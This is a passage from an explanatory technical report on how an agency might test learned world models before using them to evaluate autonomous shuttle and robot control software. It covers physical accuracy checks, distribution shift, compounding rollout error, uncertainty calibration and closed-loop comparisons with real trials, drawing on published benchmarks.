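| The same for metal | 2.67 m/s² | 0.43 m/s² |
| Acceleration of a falling ball | 9.81 m/s² | 1.84 m/s² |
| Period of a pendulum | 1.06 s | 1.83 s |
| Share of momentum passed on in a Newton's cradle | about 1 | 0.76 |

Some of these motions had the right mathematical form but the wrong numbers. The pendulum generated by Google's Genie 3 fitted the equation for a swinging pendulum almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.99, but each swing took 1.90 s, which was too long. A pendulum's period is proportional to √(L/g), where L is its length and g is the acceleration due to gravity, so this one moved as if gravity were less than a third of its real strength or the string were more than three times as long. A judge asked whether the pendulum swung regularly would not have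 caught the error.

Such slow motion matters when someone tests a policy inside the model. At 1.84 m/s², a crate takes about 1.1 s to fall 1.10 m off a lorry instead of 0.47 s. The policy gets an extra 0.6 s to react, in which a shuttle at 50 km/h travels almost 9 m. The models in this study generate general video, but a buyer can run the same test on a driving simulator.

A wrong value for gravity also distorts measurements of friction. An object that slides down a slope of angle θ has an acceleration of a = g(sin θ − μ cos θ), so a tester can calculate the friction coefficient as

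μ = tan θ − a / (g cos θ)

If an object slides down a 30° slope with an acceleration of 1.0 m/s², the friction coefficient is 0.46 under normal gravity, but only 0.20 if the model's gravity is 3.06 m/s². The tester should therefore also drop an object in the same scene to measure g.

Wang, Feng and colleagues tested three widely used physics engines, which simulate motion using equations, and none was accurate across all the tasks. For a bouncing ball, even the best engine's error was more than 15 times the typical variation between real trials. A tester who uses such an engine as the reference environment should first check it against real measurements of the kind of motion being tested.

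A physically consistent model can therefore still be inaccurate. A generated street can keep every object in place, conserve momentum and obey the braking equation exactly, yet have a friction coefficient of 0.5 where the real road has 0.4, an error far outside the Mill Street tolerance. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators*, warn that a model refined on its own rollouts can develop such errors, for example by "forgetting" friction, while remaining self-consistent.

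Full consistency is not always necessary. Chen and Zhu describe V-JEPA, which predicts entirely in an internal state instead of generating pixels. For Mill Street, a model could take the shuttle's speed and the measured friction and output only the stopping point, so it would not need to track pedestrians or keep walls straight. A tester could still check whether the stopping distance quadruples when the speed doubles. For more complicated internal states, researchers can train a small network, called a probe, to read out a quantity such as momentum. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

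What a model can safely leave out depends on its use. A model used for driving near people must have object permanence, because the planner has to allow for a pedestrian who has stepped behind a parked van.

### What a pass permits an assessor to conclude

If a model passes, the assessor can conclude that it broke none of the tested laws in the tested scenes by more than the measurement could detect. With the 30-frame clip, a result of 8.8 m/s² shows only that gravity is roughly right. Fitting a parabola to all 16 positions would support a more precise claim, but only about similar falls. It would not show how the model handles wet roads or poured liquids, or whether it works in unfamiliar conditions, where Kang and colleagues found that learned physical laws can fail.

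The number of clips also limits what evaluators can conclude from a pass. If a model makes a pedestrian vanish in 1% of rollouts, it has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of passing a test of 100 independent clips. A failure can be more conclusive, since one confirmed disappearance refutes a claim that pedestrians never vanish.

These checks cost much less than a day on a test track, so the agency should run them first. If pedestrians vanish from the generated crossing, the agency can send the model back to the vendor without staging any stops on the track. If the model passes, the agency still has to compare the model's predicted stopping points with real ones.

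## Testing unfamiliar conditions and long predictions

A model that predicts stops accurately on the roads in its training data can still fail on other roads. It can also predict the next three seconds correctly but not the next thirty. An assessor needs to know how quickly accuracy falls as roads differ more from the training data and as predictions extend further ahead, because the streets around a shuttle keep changing and a planner may rely on longer predictions than those tested.

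### Six axes of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model learned from and the conditions it meets in use. Six axes cover most of what can change for a robot or a vehicle:

| Axis | What changes | Example for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | Layout, background, light, weather | A new bus stop beside the crossing |
| Object | Kind, number or size of things | A pedestrian pushing a wheelbarrow |
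| Physical parameter | Friction, mass, stiffness | Friction of 0.4 after training on 0.5 to 0.7 |
| Action source | Who or what chooses the commands | A planner that brakes later than any driver did |
| Robot body | Shape, joints, size | A longer version of the shuttle |
| Sensor | Camera position, lens, noise | A camera mounted 20 cm higher |

Each axis needs its own test, because a model can handle one change and fail at another. *Learning 3D-Gaussian Simulators from RGB Videos* (2025) changed the scene by removing the ground from under objects, and a video model based on Nvidia's Cosmos often left them hanging in the air. For robot bodies, *XEWorld* (2026) concludes that models transfer to a new robot if it looks like the ones they were trained on, whether or not it moves like them. If so, a repainted arm could be harder to predict than one with a different joint. *Apple-π* (2026) found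 that video models did worse on real footage than on simulated, although the physical laws were the same in both. For actions, *MIND* (2026) has 200 videos that share one set of possible commands and another 50 with different sets.

Whether a condition is unfamiliar depends on the training data, so the agency should ask the vendor which speeds, friction values, cameras and vehicles that data covers. A vendor that started from a model trained on internet video may not know.

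### Building the test set

Developers usually test a model on a random share of their recordings that they kept out of training. Suppose the vendor has recorded 10,000 stops, all on roads with friction between 0.5 and 0.7, and holds back 1,000 at random. Testing on those 1,000 shows how well the model predicts other stops in that friction range, but can't show whether it fails at 0.4. A random split of any size therefore doesn't test any of the six axes.

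A tester should begin with a familiar baseline and change one factor at a time, keeping the commands and everything else the same, then change factors in combination. If each of the six factors is either familiar or unfamiliar, there are 64 possible conditions. A reasonable start is to test 22 of them: the baseline, the six that change one factor and the 15 that change two.

Testing changes in pairs matters because their effects on the error do not always add. Suppose the model's predicted stop is 0.3 m too short in the baseline, 0.6 m too short on a wetter road and 0.5 m too short with a higher camera. The wetter road then adds 0.3 m and the higher camera 0.2 m. If these effects added, both changes together would give an error of 0.8 m, which is within the one metre that the Mill Street claim allows. The actual error might be 1.9 m, for instance because the higher camera captures reflections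 on the wet surface that the lower one missed. *Apple-π* similarly found that models generally did worse when a scene involved several physical laws than when it involved one.

In *ACWM-Phys*, Xue, Chen and colleagues (2026) built eight simulated environments, each with one deliberate shift, and trained a separate model from scratch for each. The table gives the mean squared error, multiplied by 1,000, in the parts of the picture where something moves.

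| Environment | Shift | Familiar test | Shifted test | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push cubes | Number of cubes | 11.43 | 7.47 | 0.7 |
| Stack cubes | Target position | 10.93 | 13.40 | 1.2 |
| Push a rope | Length of the rope | 2.61 | 12.86 | 4.9 |
| Move a cloth | Size of the cloth | 63.68 | 93.67 | 1.5 |
| Push sand | More grains | 6.22 | 15.54 | 2.5 |
| Pour water | Amount of water | 11.81 | 14.21 | 1.2 |
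| Seven-joint arm | Larger workspace | 13.45 | 53.80 | 4.0 |
| Two-link arm | New target areas | 5.63 | 8.89 | 1.6 |

With the rope, the error in the moving parts rose almost fivefold, but SSIM for the whole picture fell only from 0.988 to 0.985. If a vendor reported SSIM alone, the model would appear hardly affected by the shift. When the amount of water changed, the predicted arm still followed the right path, but some of the water occasionally disappeared.

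The error for the cubes fell under the shift, so the shifted test may have been easier. This kind of comparison doesn't separate a test's difficulty from its unfamiliarity. To do that, a tester can train a second model on data that includes the shifted condition and run both models on the same test. The difference between their errors is then the effect of unfamiliarity.

A larger benchmark pairs each original condition with altered versions. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AxE*, collected 1,103 recordings of people and simulated robots handling objects and formed 981 pairs, which differ in one or more of eight factors. Software turns each generated video into a list of events and compares it with the events in the recording. A model's fidelity, f, is high if the right events happen at the right time. The benchmark then measures how well fidelity holds up between the original o and the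 variant v:

stability = 1 − Σ|f(v) − f(o)| / Σ(f(v) + f(o))

A pair that scores 0.3 and 0.1 has a stability of 0.5. Among 20 video generators, the highest fidelity was 13 out of 100 and the highest stability was 0.55. The formula also penalises a model for doing better on the variant, so low stability means inconsistent results, not necessarily worse ones. Average fidelity on originals and variants never differed by more than 3.2 points. Some of the variation may come from randomness in the generator, which a tester could measure by running the same condition twice.

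The published scores pool all eight factors, so readers cannot tell which change lowers performance most. The factors most important for braking have the fewest test pairs, with only 10 that alter physical conditions such as friction or mass and 16 that alter the body that acts.

### Whether models learn laws or imitate examples

The best-known controlled study of this question is *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained video models from scratch on videos from a simple two-dimensional simulator, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. In the first part of the study, the videos showed a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, or a ball flying in an arc. Each model received three frames and generated the rest, and software measured the error in the balls' speed.

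For a ball in constant motion, with a size and speed within the training range, a small model trained on 30,000 videos had an error of 0.022. A model with 310 million weights, trained on three million videos, had an error of 0.012, which is almost perfect because the measuring software alone produces an error of 0.010. When the ball's size or speed was outside the training range, the larger model's error was 0.427, about 35 times as large. More data and larger models did not reliably reduce this error. A medium-sized model's error fell from 0.433 to 0.328 and then rose to 0.358 as the number of training videos grew from 30,000 to three million.

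The second part tested new combinations of familiar objects. Each scene contained four of eight kinds of object, which gives 70 combinations, and ten of these never appeared in training. When the model had trained on six combinations, people judged 67% of its videos of unseen combinations physically abnormal. This fell to 18% when it had trained on 30 combinations and 10% when it had trained on 60. For a smaller model trained on the same 60, the figure was 24%. Kang and colleagues conclude that the variety of training data matters more than the volume, but this experiment cannot separate their effects because each added combination brought another 100,000 videos.

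Another of their experiments does separate them, by keeping the number of videos at 200,000 and leaving out a range of speeds. With a wide gap between slow and fast balls, the model turned medium speeds into slow or fast ones. With a narrow gap, it mostly filled in the missing speeds correctly. For collisions, errors were small for unseen pairs of speeds inside the convex hull of the training data (the area a rubber band stretched around all the training points would enclose) and large for pairs outside it.

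Suppose the Mill Street vendor recorded stops at 20 and 50 km/h on dry roads but only at 20 km/h on wet ones. Both speeds and both road conditions appear in the data, but a fast stop on a wet road, the most dangerous stop in the claim, lies outside the region the data spans. An assessor who checks the range of each factor separately would miss this gap.

Outside the training range, the models seemed to copy the nearest training example. After training on fast balls moving in both directions, one model sometimes made a slow ball reverse. Another, trained on red balls and blue squares, turned a blue ball into a square. In all 1,400 test cases, it changed the object's shape to the one paired with that color in training.

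Newer evidence partly contradicts these findings. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) took six video generators pretrained on other video and trained them further on 5,206 simulated clips of a lamp hanging from a shaking ceiling. The lamps' effective lengths, which set how fast they swing, ranged from 0.81 to 1.51 m. In tests at 0.70 and 1.76 m, three of the models always produced swings that implied a length outside the training range and on the correct side. The typical error of the best model, Wan, was at most 6.3%. Copying the nearest training example would have given an error of 14% to 17%.

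Li, Wang and colleagues also trained two models from scratch on the same clips. Their error on 120 validation cases was about half of Wan's, but they extrapolated to the new lengths in only 14 to 18 of 36 trials, while Wan did so in all 36. In scenes with three lamps, they merged the lamps into one central object. A buyer who chose by validation error would therefore have picked a model that was less reliable under unfamiliar conditions.

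Earlier training therefore seems to help, which could explain much of the disagreement, since Kang and colleagues trained all their video models from scratch. The evidence is narrow, however. The lamps hung against a black background, the new lengths were close to the old ones, and the generators' earlier training may have included swinging lamps. When the test began with a single image of a lamp held at 60°, two of the six models left the lamp motionless at that angle, although they swung it correctly when given two seconds of motion first. In a related test, a version of Wan made a rocking block lose only 31% of the speed it should have lost when it hit the floor. An assessor should vary how much input the model receives before it starts predicting, and should test impacts separately from smooth motion.

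The model's design may also matter. *Learning 3D-Gaussian Simulators from RGB Videos* reports that its own simulator, which tracks positions in three dimensions, still gave stable rollouts when the ground was missing. The paper supports this with examples rather than measured error rates.

### How errors grow

In a rollout, an early mistake becomes part of the input for everything that follows. Suppose that as long as a rollout is still correct, the chance that the next step diverges from reality is at most δ. The first step is then correct with a probability of at least 1 − δ. If it is, the second step is correct with at least the same probability, so both are correct with a probability of at least (1 − δ)². After H steps,

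P(divergence) ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)ᴴ

For δ = 0.1% and a rollout of 300 steps, which lasts ten seconds at 30 steps a second, the bound is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26%. A full stop from 50 km/h on the wet road takes about 3.5 seconds, or 106 steps, and the bound is 10%. To keep the bound for 300 steps below 1%, the model would have to diverge at no more than about one step in 30,000.

The result is an upper limit that applies even if the steps are not independent, provided the error rate is at most 0.1% in every situation the rollout can reach. An average of 0.1% over a test set is not enough, because the errors may all occur in one condition, such as rain at dusk. If the assessor knows only that 0.1% of rollouts are wrong at each step, and not whether they are the same rollouts, the limit over 300 steps is the sum, 300 × 0.1% = 30%. If the same rollouts are wrong at every step, the true figure is 0.1%.

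The calculation also treats a prediction as either right or wrong, whereas most errors start small and grow. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a bound on their size. Let eₖ be the distance between the predicted and the true state after k steps, ε the largest error the model adds in one step, and L the largest factor by which the real dynamics can stretch the distance between two states in one step. The new distance is at most the stretched old one plus the new error:

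eₖ₊₁ ≤ L eₖ + ε

Starting from e₀ = 0 and applying this repeatedly gives

e_H ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹)

*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026), which applies the factor to the learned dynamics, distinguishes three cases. With an error of 1 mm per step over 300 steps, they work out as follows:

| L | Behaviour | Largest error after 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Old errors shrink | 9.5 cm |
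| 1 | Old errors persist | 30 cm |
| 1.01 | Old errors grow | 1.9 m |

A difference of 1% in L thus decides whether the prediction stays within a metre.

Real errors can grow faster than a tester expects from one-step results, because a rollout that drifts reaches states unlike the training data, where ε is larger. Errors in the same direction also add up. If the model's braking is too strong by a constant 0.1 m/s², the predicted position is wrong by 5 cm after one second and by 45 cm after three. Contact can amplify errors even more because it changes the dynamics suddenly, and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* lists such changes among the reasons why long rollouts fail. A gripper that is 1 mm too far to the left may miss the handle, so no moderate value of L describes the step.

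Errors can also cancel or fade. Independent errors that average zero partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of steps. When a swinging object loses energy, errors in its starting state gradually matter less. For the lamps, Li, Wang and colleagues generated 12 seconds in six two-second windows. Independent errors would have made the last window about 2.4 times as inaccurate as the first. Instead, the error grew almost in proportion to the number of windows, partly because a small delay carried over from each window to the next. Giving the model the true preceding frames removed 61% to 76% of the horizontal error after the first window.

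That comparison is itself a useful test because it separates errors already in the model's input from errors the model adds. *SkyJEPA* (2026), a study of quadrotor drones, divides the error of a free-running rollout by the error when the model receives the true state at each step. Early in the flight, the ratio was sometimes below 1, so a short test could suggest that errors do not accumulate. Scores can fall over longer rollouts, as they did in WorldOracle, so the tester should measure error at the horizon the use requires and report when it first exceeds the permitted limit.

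*Mitigating Compounding Error via Video Representation Regularization* (2026) reports that scaling up training data does not effectively solve compounding error in video models that generate frames in sequence. Another approach is to re-encode the generated frames at intervals. *RoboAlign-R1* (2026) shows that this can keep the error bounded over a rollout of any length, but only if inherited errors shrink between re-encodings. The paper describes its derivation as stylised.

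### Whether a model can signal its own ignorance

A model's wrong prediction is less dangerous when it comes with a warning, because the shuttle can slow down. Wang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the environment, as when the same grip lifts a carton in seven attempts out of ten. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and it is the kind that should rise in unfamiliar conditions.

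The simplest way to estimate a model's uncertainty is with an ensemble, a group of models trained separately on the same task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes disagreement between them as a warning that they may be extrapolating. A tester can score an ensemble by checking whether its members disagree most where their errors are largest. Disagreement gives no warning when all the members have learned the same mistake. Five models trained on roads with a friction of 0.5 might all predict that the shuttle will stop in 19.5 to 19.9 m, when it actually needs 24.6 m.

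Some models estimate their own uncertainty. C³, the system in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (2025), generates a video and a map of its confidence in each part of the picture. In one example, it marked the areas hidden behind a robot as uncertain. Such estimates should be calibrated, so that predictions made with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. The usual calibration score is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by the size of each group.

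A model can be well calibrated on average but overconfident in unfamiliar conditions. Suppose it states 90% confidence in each of 1,000 predictions and is right in 846 of 900 familiar scenes and 54 of 100 unfamiliar ones. Its overall calibration error is zero because 900 predictions are correct, but it is wrong in 46% of the unfamiliar scenes. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, warns that methods such as C³ guarantee calibration only within the distribution of the training data.

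Conformal prediction puts a margin around a prediction without relying on the model's own confidence. The agency could measure the model's error in 99 stops not used in training and sort the errors by size. If the 90th smallest is 0.8 m, it adds a margin of 0.8 m on either side of each new prediction. The real stopping point then has at least a 90% chance of falling inside the margin, provided that the new stop and the 99 earlier ones are exchangeable, meaning that any order of the 100 would have been equally likely. A guarantee of 99.9% would need at least 999 earlier stops. Testers score the method by how often the margin contains the real stopping point and how wide the margin is.

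A shift in conditions breaks the assumption of exchangeability. If all 99 stops took place on dry roads, the 0.8 m margin is too small for a wet road where the model is wrong by 4.9 m. Even without a shift, the 90% coverage is an average over all stops, so the margin may cover nearly all dry stops and few wet ones. The agency should therefore calculate separate margins for wet and dry roads. To set a margin for a whole rollout, it should take the largest error from each rollout and sort those errors, because 90% coverage at every step does not mean that 90% of rollouts stay inside the margin throughout.

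An out-of-distribution detector measures how far an input lies from the training data and raises an alarm above a set threshold. Detectors are usually scored by the probability that they rank a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one, and guessing scores 50%. Because a detector measures unfamiliarity rather than prediction error, it may raise an alarm over a new roadside advertisement that does not affect braking, yet miss a slippery road that looks ordinary. It should also take the command into account, since full braking may be unfamiliar even on a familiar street.

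False alarms are a further problem when unfamiliar scenes are rare. Suppose 1% of scenes are unfamiliar, and a detector flags 95% of those but also 5% of familiar ones. Over 10,000 scenes, it will raise 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones. Operators may start to ignore the alarms if about five in six are false.

Evaluators should test all four methods under the same single-factor and combined shifts as the predictions, including kinds of shift that the developer did not use to set any threshold. A method passes if its warning comes before the error exceeds the permitted limit.

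### Events nobody thought to include

A tester can only vary factors that somebody has listed. Automated search can find dangerous combinations of those factors that no person would have thought of, but it won't produce a flooded crossing if nobody listed flooding.

Records of ordinary operation can at least indicate how often such surprises will occur. In 1953, the statistician I. J. Good published an estimate based on an idea of Alan Turing's. If observers sort n random events into kinds, the share of future events that will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by n. If the agency records 10,000 trips over the Mill Street crossing and 12 kinds of situation occur only once, such as a loose horse or a fallen lamp post, then about 0.12% of future trips should bring something new. At 100 trips a day, that is about one every eight days.

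The estimate depends on how finely the observers divide situations into kinds. It also assumes that the future will resemble the period they recorded, so an estimate based on summer records is a poor guide to winter. The estimate doesn't show how the model will respond or how serious the consequences will be, since a loose horse and a harmless balloon each count as one event.

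## Comparing results inside the model with results in reality

An agency that wants to test driving software in a world model needs to know whether the software's successes and failures in the model match those on the street. Replaying commands can't show this, so the comparison has to be closed-loop, with the same policy driving in both places.

### The closed-loop procedure

The comparison has five steps:

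1. Choose several policies and freeze them. Run each one in the reference environment, and record the first images, the machine's state, the instruction and the outcome.
2. Keep these runs out of the world model's training data.
3. Start the world model from the same images, state and instruction. The policy chooses a command, the model generates the next images, and the policy chooses again.
4. Judge success by the same rules in both places.
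5. Repeat the reference runs from the same starting conditions, and compare the two sets as if the second had come from a world model.

WMBench, the benchmark in *GigaWorld-1*, follows the first four steps. *WorldFailBench*, by Zhang and colleagues, adds the fifth in its simulated environments.

The fifth step shows how much disagreement is due to chance. Suppose a policy succeeds in 60% of drives. Its measured success rate over 50 independent drives has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the difference between two such batches has a standard deviation of about 10 points. A model whose prediction is off by 10 points may therefore be no less accurate than a second batch of real drives.

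Rollout length and the policy's non-visual input can both distort the result. If a rollout ends too soon, a slow success counts as a failure. Zhang and colleagues let each rollout run for 1.2 times as long as the reference run, then extended 3,500 failed rollouts to check this limit. Only 17 of them went on to succeed. The non-visual input consists of readings such as joint angles or speed. One of their seven models predicts these readings, while the others calculate them from the commands. Calculating a shuttle's speed from its brake commands requires an assumption about friction, and a wrong assumption would give the policy the wrong speed even if the images were correct.

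### Rank, correlation and absolute error

Suppose the agency tests three versions of the shuttle's software:

| Version | Real success | Predicted success | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 60% | +40 points |
| B | 40% | 70% | +30 points |
| C | 60% | 80% | +20 points |

Choromanski and colleagues weight ranking mistakes by their size. For each policy, they take the largest real difference in success between it and any policy that the model wrongly ranks above or below it, then average these values over all policies. Here the model ranks the versions correctly, so the score is zero. If it had swapped B and C, which really differ by 20 points, the three values would be 0, 20 and 20, for an average of about 13 points.

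Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs of real rates x and predicted rates y follow a straight line:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

The real rates differ from their mean by −20, 0 and 20, and the predicted rates by −10, 0 and 10. The correlation is therefore 400 / √(800 × 200) = 1, which is perfect, but the average absolute error is 30 points. If the agency requires 75% success in the model, version C passes with 80%, although it fails 40% of real drives.

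A developer who only wants the best of the three versions needs the correct ranking, while a buyer with a pass mark needs predictions with a small absolute error or a reliable way to correct them. In this example, the real success rate is twice the predicted rate, minus 100 percentage points, so a real rate of 75% corresponds to a predicted 87.5%. But this relationship is based on three versions tested on one set of drives, and it may not hold for a fourth version or in the rain.

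Correlation also depends on how much the policies differ. Suppose three policies succeed in 10%, 50% and 90% of real drives, and the model's estimates of those rates are off by +10, −10 and −5 points. The correlation between estimated and real success rates is 0.98. With the same errors, policies that succeed in 48%, 50% and 52% of real drives give a correlation of −0.61. A vendor can therefore get a high correlation by including one very bad policy, even though the practical decision is often between two versions almost equally good.

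### Studies that found agreement

*WorldEval* (2025) turns an existing video generator into a simulator for testing the policies of real robots. The generator receives the policy network's internal representation of the action instead of motor commands. These representations come from a pool of policies, so a tester should also try a policy from outside that pool.

Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, tested robot policies in a video model driven by the robot's actions, a system now called WorldGym. They ran each policy repeatedly and had a vision-language model judge its success. The video model preserved the relative ranking of the policies and closely reproduced the robot arm's movements, but realistic contact with objects remained difficult to simulate. They present such a model as a starting point for evaluation before deployment, a modest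 claim that fits their evidence.

Google DeepMind's study is a much larger comparison with real robots and included more than 1,600 real trials. Choromanski and colleagues tested eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on five tasks, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box. They used 80 combinations of scene and instruction, some with spelling mistakes or in another language. Each rollout lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether it succeeded.

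The Veo simulator ranked the eight versions accurately, and its predicted success rates correlated strongly with the real ones. But the predicted rates were too low, so a fixed pass mark would have rejected some policies that deserved to pass. Underestimating success rates is usually safer than overestimating them.

Choromanski and colleagues also changed the scenes. An image editor added a coloured cloth, a small soft toy, a large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. A second model generated the views from the other cameras, and the researchers built matching scenes with real props. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would matter least and the unfamiliar object most. The correlation across the four changes was 0.86, and the weighted ranking error was 0.06, or 6 points.

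Four data points are weak evidence for a correlation. If two sets of four numbers are unrelated and normally distributed, every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely, so a value of 0.86 or more occurs by chance 7% of the time. The study also compared five versions of the policy under each change. Agreement was strong for the cloth and the toys, but every version did so badly with unfamiliar objects that they were hard to tell apart.

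The simulator was also useful for finding dangerous behaviour. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it closed a laptop with scissors inside when told to close the laptop. Choromanski and colleagues recreated both situations with props, and the real robot behaved the same way. Finding dangers like this doesn't require accurate success rates, because a tester can check each suspected danger separately. However, this method does not reveal dangers that the model fails to generate.

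WMBench contains 2,989 paired recordings of eight tasks. About half show people operating a robot, and the rest show policies succeeding or failing. The 324,000 rollouts in *GigaWorld-1* are short segments of simulated runs, sampled from the entries of more than 100 teams in a public challenge. A complete run consists of 20 to 30 segments, so the rollouts are equivalent to roughly 11,000 to 16,000 runs.

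People scored each complete run from 0 to 3:

| Score | Outcome compared with the real run | Video |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Correct | Accurate |
| 2 | Correct | Flawed |
| 1 | Wrong | Stable |
| 0 | Wrong | Badly distorted |

An average of these scores mixes accuracy with appearance. A model that always scores 1 gets every outcome wrong, yet it has the same average as a model that scores 2 half the time and 0 otherwise, which gets half the outcomes right. *GigaWorld-1* reports that some video metrics predict this score well, including a measure of object stability that has a correlation of 0.88 with it. Some correlation is expected because the score itself rewards good video. The correlation of −0.45 for background stability, a measure on which a frozen picture can do well, is more informative.

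To replace human scorers, the same researchers trained an AI judge. It gave the same score as people for 87.8% of more than 5,000 videos and came within one point for 99.2%. But one point can separate a wrong outcome, scored 1, from a correct one, scored 2, so a safety assessor should ask how often the judge confused the two.

The comparison closest to a buyer's needs covers four tasks, including putting a banana in a basket and folding boxes. The challenge models used for comparison often overestimated success, while the researchers' own model, also called GigaWorld-1, came closer to the real rates. The researchers advertise a 14.9% improvement in "evaluator alignment", but that is the gain over one of the baselines in an average of six video metrics. The gain over the best baseline was 11.6%, and neither figure measures how closely predicted success rates match real ones. The researchers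 built both the benchmark and the model that came first.

Their longer tests suggest caution about eight-second trials. The average PSNR of one video generator, SVD, fell from 14.1 in the first eight seconds to 8.7 in the next eight. Veo was not in that test, and its decline could be smaller, but the SVD result shows that an eight-second trial can miss a large later drop in PSNR.

### How, where and when policies fail

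Two sets of success rates can match even if the policies fail for different reasons. *WorldFailBench* therefore also compares the type of failure, the stage at which it happens, and the change in conditions that causes it. Zhang and colleagues tested seven world models on 20 tasks in the RoboTwin simulator, using five policies and 50 reference runs per policy on each task. They also tested six of the models on ten tasks in LIBERO and on two tasks with a real humanoid robot.

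In a planning failure, the policy pursues the wrong object or does things in the wrong order. In an execution failure, it attempts the right step but misses or drops something. In one example, the reference robot drops a cloth, while the robot in the model grabs the basket instead. A developer who trusted the model would try to fix the policy's planning when its grip was at fault. Across the seven models, the average error in the frequency of these two failure types ranged from 15.9 to 33.5 points, compared with 6.1 points between repeated reference runs.

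The next table shows correlations across the five policies, calculated separately for each task and then averaged.

| World model | Success rate | Planning failures | Execution failures | Stage of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated reference runs | 0.942 | 0.796 | 0.831 | 0.903 |
| DW05 | 0.597 | 0.456 | 0.348 | 0.052 |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 0.260 | 0.336 | 0.142 | −0.004 |
| Ctrl-World | 0.173 | 0.177 | 0.204 | 0.095 |
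| A2World | 0.043 | 0.353 | −0.086 | −0.061 |
| BWM | 0.039 | −0.121 | 0.143 | 0.045 |
| Cosmos-Predict-2.5 | −0.083 | 0.008 | 0.038 | −0.046 |
| DreamDojo | −0.307 | 0.102 | −0.306 | −0.123 |

DW05 had by far the highest success-rate correlation, at 0.597, but even this model gave almost no information about the stages at which different policies fail. The high values for repeated runs show that failures are not too random to predict. In a task that involves arranging blocks by size, one policy failed while grasping the small block in 66% of simulator runs and while placing a block in 16%. In DreamDojo, the figures were 6% and 46%, so a developer relying on it would work on the wrong movement.

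Zhang and colleagues tested the conditions that cause failure by moving, turning or resizing one object until a policy's success rate changed by at least 30 percentage points between neighbouring settings. They settled on 60 such pairs and measured each setting again with ten new reference runs. They then ran the same policy ten times per setting in every world model.

Even the best model for each kind of change often misidentified the harder setting. The best models were right 68.5% of the time for position, 59.0% for orientation and 75.8% for size, while repeated reference runs agreed 95% to 100% of the time. Ctrl-World was the best model for size but was right only 35.9% of the time for orientation, so testing a model on one kind of change is a poor way to predict its accuracy on another.

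The models also understated the size of the change in 400 of 420 comparisons, or 95.2%. When a bottle was turned a further 20 degrees, one policy's real success rate fell from 100% to 0%. Four models predicted an increase, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a fall of only 20 percentage points. For a shuttle, this kind of error could hide the camera position or road surface at which the software stops working.

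The 95.2% needs careful reading because the researchers deliberately chose large changes. A model can match or understate a fall in success from 100% to 0%, but it cannot overstate one. The 420 comparisons also share settings, so they are not independent. The average errors are harder to dismiss because they ranged from 46 to 72 points across the models and kinds of change, compared with at most 2 points for repeated reference runs.

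The models were sometimes too pessimistic. In one LIBERO task, changing a book's angle from 40 to 50 degrees reduced the policy's real success rate from 100% to 70%, but three models predicted 0% at both angles. An agency using one of these models would reject the policy at both angles and would not learn which was harder.

### Why the findings differ

The Veo study and WMBench compare world models with real robots, while the figures of 0.597, 0.942 and 95.2% come from comparisons with RoboTwin, which is a simulator. The choice of reference cannot fully explain why the results differ, because results on the real humanoid also varied between tasks. A2World's correlation for failure types was 0.51 when the robot swept up rubbish and −0.21 when it collected clothes. Each correlation is based on only four policy versions, so they show that agreement varies but do not measure it precisely.

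Pooling explains part of the difference. Choromanski and colleagues calculated one success rate per policy over all 80 combinations of scene and instruction, while Zhang and colleagues calculated correlations within each task. Suppose the shuttle succeeds in 80% of stops at crossings and 40% of stops at bus bays, and the model predicts 40% and 80%. If the two kinds of stop are equally common, the actual and predicted overall rates are both 60%, and the agreement looks perfect. An agency that cares about crossings would still approve the shuttle based on a prediction that is 40 percentage points off for crossings.

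A correlation calculated from only five policies on a single task is unstable. Even if results in the model and in reality were unrelated, it would typically vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging over 20 independent tasks reduces this to about 0.11. DW05's correlation of 0.597 is therefore unlikely to be chance, but the correlations near zero can't be used to rank the weaker models.

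Training data may also matter. Zhang and colleagues further trained all seven models on the same recordings of expert runs, which contain few failures. WMBench provides recordings of failed policy runs, and GigaWorld-1 was trained on policy runs as well as demonstrations. Its better agreement with real results is consistent with the earlier finding that recorded failures reduce optimism bias, though its design also differs in other ways.

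The tasks also differed in length. The Veo trials ended after eight seconds, while some RoboTwin tasks have up to 12 stages, such as putting three bottles in a bin one after another, so early errors had more time to spread in RoboTwin. Veo was not among the seven models and may be better than them, but only a test of Veo on the same tasks could show that.

The two groups of studies are therefore compatible. A model can identify the better policy in short, familiar tasks and still be wrong about why a policy fails or which change in the scene will make it fail. Identifying the better policy may be enough for a developer choosing which version to try next on a robot, but an agency setting limits on where and when a shuttle may drive needs a model that correctly predicts which changes will cause failure and why.

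### How optimisation exploits a model's errors

All of these comparisons treat the policy as fixed. The model's errors become more dangerous when a developer uses the model to choose or train the policy. Like a planner's search over actions, this process favours options that the model overestimates. Suppose 20 versions of the shuttle's software all succeed in 60% of real drives, and the model's errors are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The highest of the 20 predictions will be about 79% on average. The version with that prediction is likely to reach a 75% pass mark, although it is no better than the other 19. Testing it again in the same model would not reveal the error, because the model would overestimate it again.

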